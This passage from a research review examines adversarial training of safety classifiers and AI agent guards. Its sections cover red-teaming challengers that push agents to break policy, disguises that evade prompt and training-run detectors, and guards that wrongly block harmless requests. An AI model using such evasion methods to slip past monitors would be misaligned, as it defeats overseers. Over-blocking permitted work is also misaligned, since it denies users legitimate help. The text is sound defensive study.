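*LLMEval-Fair* (2025) compared model rankings from a private, changing question bank with those from two public exam-style tests. It found rank correlations of about 0.65 to 0.72, where 1 means the same order. On one public test, the two most overrated models were also the best at filling in missing parts of its questions, which suggests that their training data included the test. But the comparison seems to cover few models, and the tests contain different questions, so some disagreement would be normal.

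Keeping a test private is the simplest protection, but it makes results harder for others to reproduce and doesn't seem to prevent saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found similar levels of saturation in public and private tests, though only four of the 60 tests it studied were private.

Many recent tests are refreshed automatically. LiveBench adds new problems every month, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models can compress newly published text, which depends on how well they predict it. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates new reasoning problems and checks the solutions formally. All three reduce contamination without a human challenger, but none searches for a particular model's failures, so a new sample of the usual problems can still miss a rare blind spot.

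The main drawback of human-written adversarial tests is the time they take to write. At Nie and colleagues' average times, writing the 3,200 test examples in Adversarial NLI took about 250 hours, not including the checks. Kiela and colleagues argued that such a test could be worth the effort if it lasted longer, and that seems to have been right for Adversarial NLI. Testing another model on the finished set takes only computing time, whereas measuring fooling rates requires new work for every model. A developer needs about 3,200 attempts against each model to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a fooling rate of 8 percent from one of 10 percent. Machine challengers make that many attempts practical, but the result then depends on which challenger the developer uses.

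## What the method has done for safety and security classifiers

People trying to get abuse or attacks past a classifier change their approach when the old one stops working, so developers have used dynamic adversarial data collection on safety and security classifiers since at least 2019. Retraining on decoys has usually made these classifiers harder to fool in the ways the challenger had already tried. Protection against unfamiliar attacks has varied much more, and several of the retrained classifiers blocked more harmless inputs than before.

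### How much harder the classifiers became to fool

Dinan and colleagues had crowdworkers attack a detector of offensive messages. Each worker tried to get five messages past it, with two attempts at each. The average score was 4.56 out of 5 against the original detector, 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. In the third round, 83 percent of the messages would have got past the original detector, and the retrained one caught 78 percent of those.

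The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who were not trying to fool a detector, the same number as in the three adversarial rounds combined. The original detector was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for that detector and for versions also trained on one of the new sets.

| Test | Original | With ordinary messages | With adversarial messages |
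|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Adversarial messages, third round | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The original detector scores zero because the attacks in the test were chosen for having fooled it. BERT scores zero on the first round of Adversarial NLI for the same reason. Training on ordinary messages helped little against the third round of attacks.

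Training on the adversarial messages also made the detector more likely to flag harmless messages. On the Wikipedia comments, it caught 86 percent of the offensive ones instead of 82 percent, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 85 to 71 percent, so it raised about two and a half times as many false alarms. One likely reason is that the workers wrote only offensive messages, and the harmless examples added to them were friendly small talk. The training data therefore contained many subtle insults but few harmless messages that resembled them. The version trained on ordinary offensive messages had the same small talk, and 82 percent of its alarms were still correct, so the subtlety of the adversarial messages probably mattered too.

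The improvement did not fully carry over to a new format. When workers wrote replies within a conversation instead of single messages, their average score against the best retrained detector rose to 2.89. A reply can be harmless by itself but hurtful in context, and this detector read only the reply. After training on 3,000 such replies, a detector that also read the conversation reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one that read only the reply.

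In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues measured how long people needed to find a failure in a classifier that screened a language model's continuations of short stories. The classifier was supposed to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used this task to practice for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

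The researchers retrained the classifier in three stages. Contractors wrote failures by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then rewrote passages with a tool that suggested wording changes. The researchers trained every version on 166,210 examples, replacing ordinary examples with adversarial ones, so a larger training set can't explain the results. Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes.

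An ordinary test could not have detected this improvement. Of 100,033 continuations that the researchers had not selected for injuries, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. The failures that contractors found in the final version also seemed milder, but only one researcher rated them, using ten failures per classifier. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they found failures more serious than those the contractors had found.

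Both versions missed so few injuries partly because the threshold was very strict. Ziegler and colleagues rejected any continuation the classifier scored above about 0.2 percent, including a quarter of the harmless ones. Adversarial training did not make this worse, as the false-alarm rate was 25.5 percent before and 24.5 percent after. These false alarms did little harm because the language model could write another continuation, which isn't possible when a classifier filters people's own messages. Readers also liked the filtered results about as much as unfiltered ones.

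Doubling the search time helps, but it may not be enough against a determined opponent. At 26 minutes per failure, one person could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

### Whether the challenger has to adapt

Two projects from 2026 tested whether a challenger that changes its methods as the classifier improves produces more useful training data than one that doesn't, and found only a small advantage.

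*AgentPolicyForge* trains a guard that checks each action an AI agent proposes against a written policy. The policy might allow transfers only up to $500, so the guard has to check the amount as well as the tool. A language model writes requests meant to make the agent break the policy. The framework runs the agent's proposed actions in an isolated test environment, and a program checks whether they broke a rule.

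The researchers aimed for 320 training records a round, half of them violations and half permitted actions. The permitted actions included 24 to 32 that the guard had wrongly blocked, when enough of these were available. After filtering, only 130 to 170 records remained in each round.

The challenger drew on an archive of attack strategies. In one run, the researchers added strategies that had worked against the current guard, and the archive grew from 18 to 25 strategies. In the other, the archive stayed fixed, but the challenger still wrote new requests each round. The guard could allow an action, block it or flag it for checking. The table shows results on 1,070 test tasks, half of which contained a violation. The last two columns show the results if flagged actions were also blocked.

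| Guard | Violations missed | Harmless tasks blocked | Missed, if flags block | Harmless blocked, if flags block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| Ten rounds, fixed archive | 10.8% | 6.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Ten rounds, growing archive | 8.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 12.5% |

Training with the growing archive cut missed violations by more than half but also doubled the share of harmless tasks blocked. The untrained guard had already flagged most of the violations it failed to block, so some of this change was just a shift from flagging to blocking.

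A developer could produce a similar shift without training, by blocking flagged actions in a randomly chosen 36 percent of tasks. The untrained guard would then block 7.5 percent of harmless tasks, the same as the trained one, but miss 13.8 percent of violations instead of 8.2 percent. Training therefore improved the guard's ability to tell violations from permitted actions, though by less than it appears from the first column.

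The growing archive's advantage over the fixed one is less convincing. The guard with the growing archive stopped 15 violations that the other guard did not stop, but the other guard had flagged 13 of them. The advantage disappears if a flag counts as a block. The researchers ran each version only once, so even the difference under the normal rule, where a flag does not count as a block, might not recur.

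In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks had a similar result with a detector of malicious prompts. GPT-4o wrote new attacks modeled on earlier ones. In the plain version of the loop, the earlier attacks always came from an original collection. In the targeted versions, some or all of them were attacks that the detector had missed. Chen and colleagues call these missed attacks "hard negatives", even though they belong to the class that the detector is meant to catch.

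Before the first round, they set aside about 1,000 prompts to use only for comparing detectors. A separate set is necessary because scores inside the loop also depend on how hard the challenger's latest prompts are. With the most aggressive challenger, the original detector's accuracy inside the loop fell from 95.9 to 31.8 percent, though the detector had not changed.

On the reserved prompts, the original detector was 82.1 percent accurate. After five rounds, the targeted versions scored 92.8 to 93.9 percent and the plain version scored 81.1. After ten rounds, the plain version had nearly caught up, scoring 92.8 percent against 93.0 to 94.4 for the targeted versions. Chen and colleagues conclude that targeting the detector's mistakes halves the number of rounds needed. But a version that paraphrased the plain attacks without using the detector's mistakes also reached 93.9 percent after five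 rounds. With about 1,000 test prompts, differences of about a point among these versions could be due to chance.

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The original detector flagged 29.6 percent of the harmless prompts in the reserved set, and the targeted versions flagged about 10 percent after five rounds. Detection had less room to improve because the original already caught 93 to 98 percent of each of four kinds of attack. The targeted versions raised these rates by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Each round added as many ordinary harmless prompts as attacks for both the targeted and plain versions. The plain version still flagged 36.5 percent of the reserved harmless prompts after five rounds, so the added harmless prompts alone don't explain the fall in false alarms.

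### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

Test examples kept outside the loop can still closely resemble the training data. Chen and colleagues' reserved prompts came from the same collection as the attacks that GPT-4o imitated, so the detector had probably trained on examples very similar to many of them.

Suppose a collection contains 100 examples from each of ten families of attack. If a developer sets aside 200 examples at random for testing, about 20 will come from each family, and the classifier will train on the other 80 or so. The score will show how well it recognizes new examples of familiar attacks. If the developer instead trains the classifier on nine families and tests it on the tenth, the score will show how well it handles a kind of attack it wasn't trained on. This test is stricter, and a better guide to what happens when an opponent abandons a familiar attack and invents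 another. Fomin's detector of malicious prompts did worse in a similar test, which held out whole datasets.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, compared familiar and held-out families directly. Their classifier uses nine measurements from a graphics chip, such as its temperature and power use, to detect whether the chip is training an AI model. Rules that limit large training runs would need such a detector, because a developer could disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model.

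Over five rounds, the researchers invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, they designed the disguises with full knowledge of how the previous classifier worked. The table gives the lowest and highest share of disguised training detected in each round. "Held out" means the classifier trained on other families of disguise but not the one used in the test.

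| Round | Before retraining | Family in training | Family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, classifier known to the evader | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

When each family was held out in turn, detection averaged 95.2 percent over the first four rounds and 92.2 percent over all five. These averages overstate how well the classifier would do against an opponent who can choose the disguise, because detection was below 90 percent for five of the 20 families and only 42.6 percent for the worst.

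The results were much better for training spread over several chips, where the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of each held-out family. This case matters more to regulators because large training runs need many chips. But the largest machine in the experiments had eight chips, far fewer than a modern training run uses. The same two researchers invented all 20 families, so a real opponent might invent one less like the others.

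Over the whole dataset, the classifier detected 98.9 percent of training and raised false alarms on 3.1 percent of other work. Rahman and Tajdari do not give a separate false-alarm rate for each round or held-out family. Some of the improvement in detection could therefore come from the classifier flagging more work of every kind, as with the guard in *AgentPolicyForge*.

That guard's second test set used scenarios from groups missing from the training data, but with the same ten kinds of policy, such as spending limits and restricted records. Missed violations on this set fell from 17.1 to 7.9 percent over ten rounds, which shows that the guard could apply familiar rules in new settings. The test didn't measure whether it could enforce a new kind of rule. In a small pilot with 180 cases from a different simulator, missed violations fell from 20 to 2.2 percent, but the share of harmless actions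 blocked rose by about 13 points.

### When guards block harmless lookalikes

If most of the disguised or oddly worded examples in a training set are harmful, a classifier can learn to treat odd wording as a sign of harm. This is an annotation artifact that the loop creates, rather than one that comes from crowdworkers' habits. Ding's webshell detector had this problem when its training data contained no harmless look-alikes.

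The obvious remedy is to disguise harmless examples too. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* for a small guard model that screens requests in Russian and English. They paired each harmful training example with a harmless one from the same subject area where they could, and applied the same eight disguises to both kinds, so a disguise alone should not have revealed the label.

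Over six rounds of new data and one change to the training objective, the guard still could not catch more disguised harm and block fewer disguised harmless requests at the same time. Improving one repeatedly made the other worse. The finished guard blocked 5.3 percent of a set of 450 harmless requests as originally written and 13.9 percent of the disguised versions. Disguise also raised its miss rate on harmful requests from 4.1 to 12.3 percent.

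A disguise hides some of the information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so the guard's scores for the two overlap more. Moving the threshold to catch more harmful requests then blocks more harmless ones. A larger model might recognize disguised requests better, but Oblakov and colleagues used the same small model throughout, so their experiments can't show whether the guard lacked data or capacity.

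The test sets used during development also understated the problem. The researchers had reserved another set before development began and tested the finished guard on it once. It included harmless replies that a chatbot had given to attempted attacks, often while playing a role the attacker had assigned. The guard flagged 40 of these 71 replies (56 percent), compared with 4.3 and 19.3 percent of harmless replies in the two development sets.

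Other guards can be just as sensitive to how a request looks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two guards that blocked 99 or 100 percent of plainly worded harmful requests. Judging by the reported gaps in blocking rates between harmful and harmless requests, these guards also blocked 76 to 81 percent of harmless requests from a deliberately difficult set. A third guard caught 81 percent of the harmful requests but blocked only about 10 percent of the difficult harmless ones.

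The 76 to 81 percent block rate is a poor guide to how often these guards would block ordinary users, because the benchmark selects harmless requests that are hard to recognize as harmless. Scores on any adversarial test set have the same limits. On ordinary harmless requests, the same two guards blocked 11 to 14 percent. Zhang and colleagues stand by the general pattern but not the exact rates, since harmless requests were only a small part of their study. There is also no evidence that adversarial retraining made these guards so cautious.

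In *PGuard* (2026), different versions of a guard blocked 6 to 15 percent of requests in two tests of over-blocking, but only about 4 to 5 percent of harmless requests from real use.

Guards for AI agents can also stop useful work. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a guard that checks an agent's actions against a policy, using six AI assistants. The guard blocked 21 to 58 percent of the attempted changes in tasks with an attacker, but also 18 to 38 percent of those in harmless tasks. Some of the changes it blocked in harmless tasks may have deserved blocking. Still, every assistant did worse on harmless tasks with the guard than without it, by an average of 5.9 points. A more lenient guard blocked at most 6 percent of the changes in harmless tasks, and at most 25 percent of those in tasks with an attacker.

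When attacks are rare, even a small rise in over-blocking means many harmless tasks are blocked for each extra attack stopped. If 100 of every 100,000 tasks contained an attack, then at the rates *AgentPolicyForge* reports before and after training with the growing archive, the trained guard would stop about 11 more attacks and block about 3,900 more harmless tasks, or roughly 340 for each extra attack stopped. That might be acceptable if the attacks are attempts to empty bank accounts, but absurd if they are attempts to claim extra loyalty points. When the researchers plotted the guard's progress, they gave a percentage point of missed violations the same weight as a point of blocked harmless tasks. This is reasonable only when attacks are about as common as harmless tasks, or when an attack does far more damage than wrongly blocking a harmless task.
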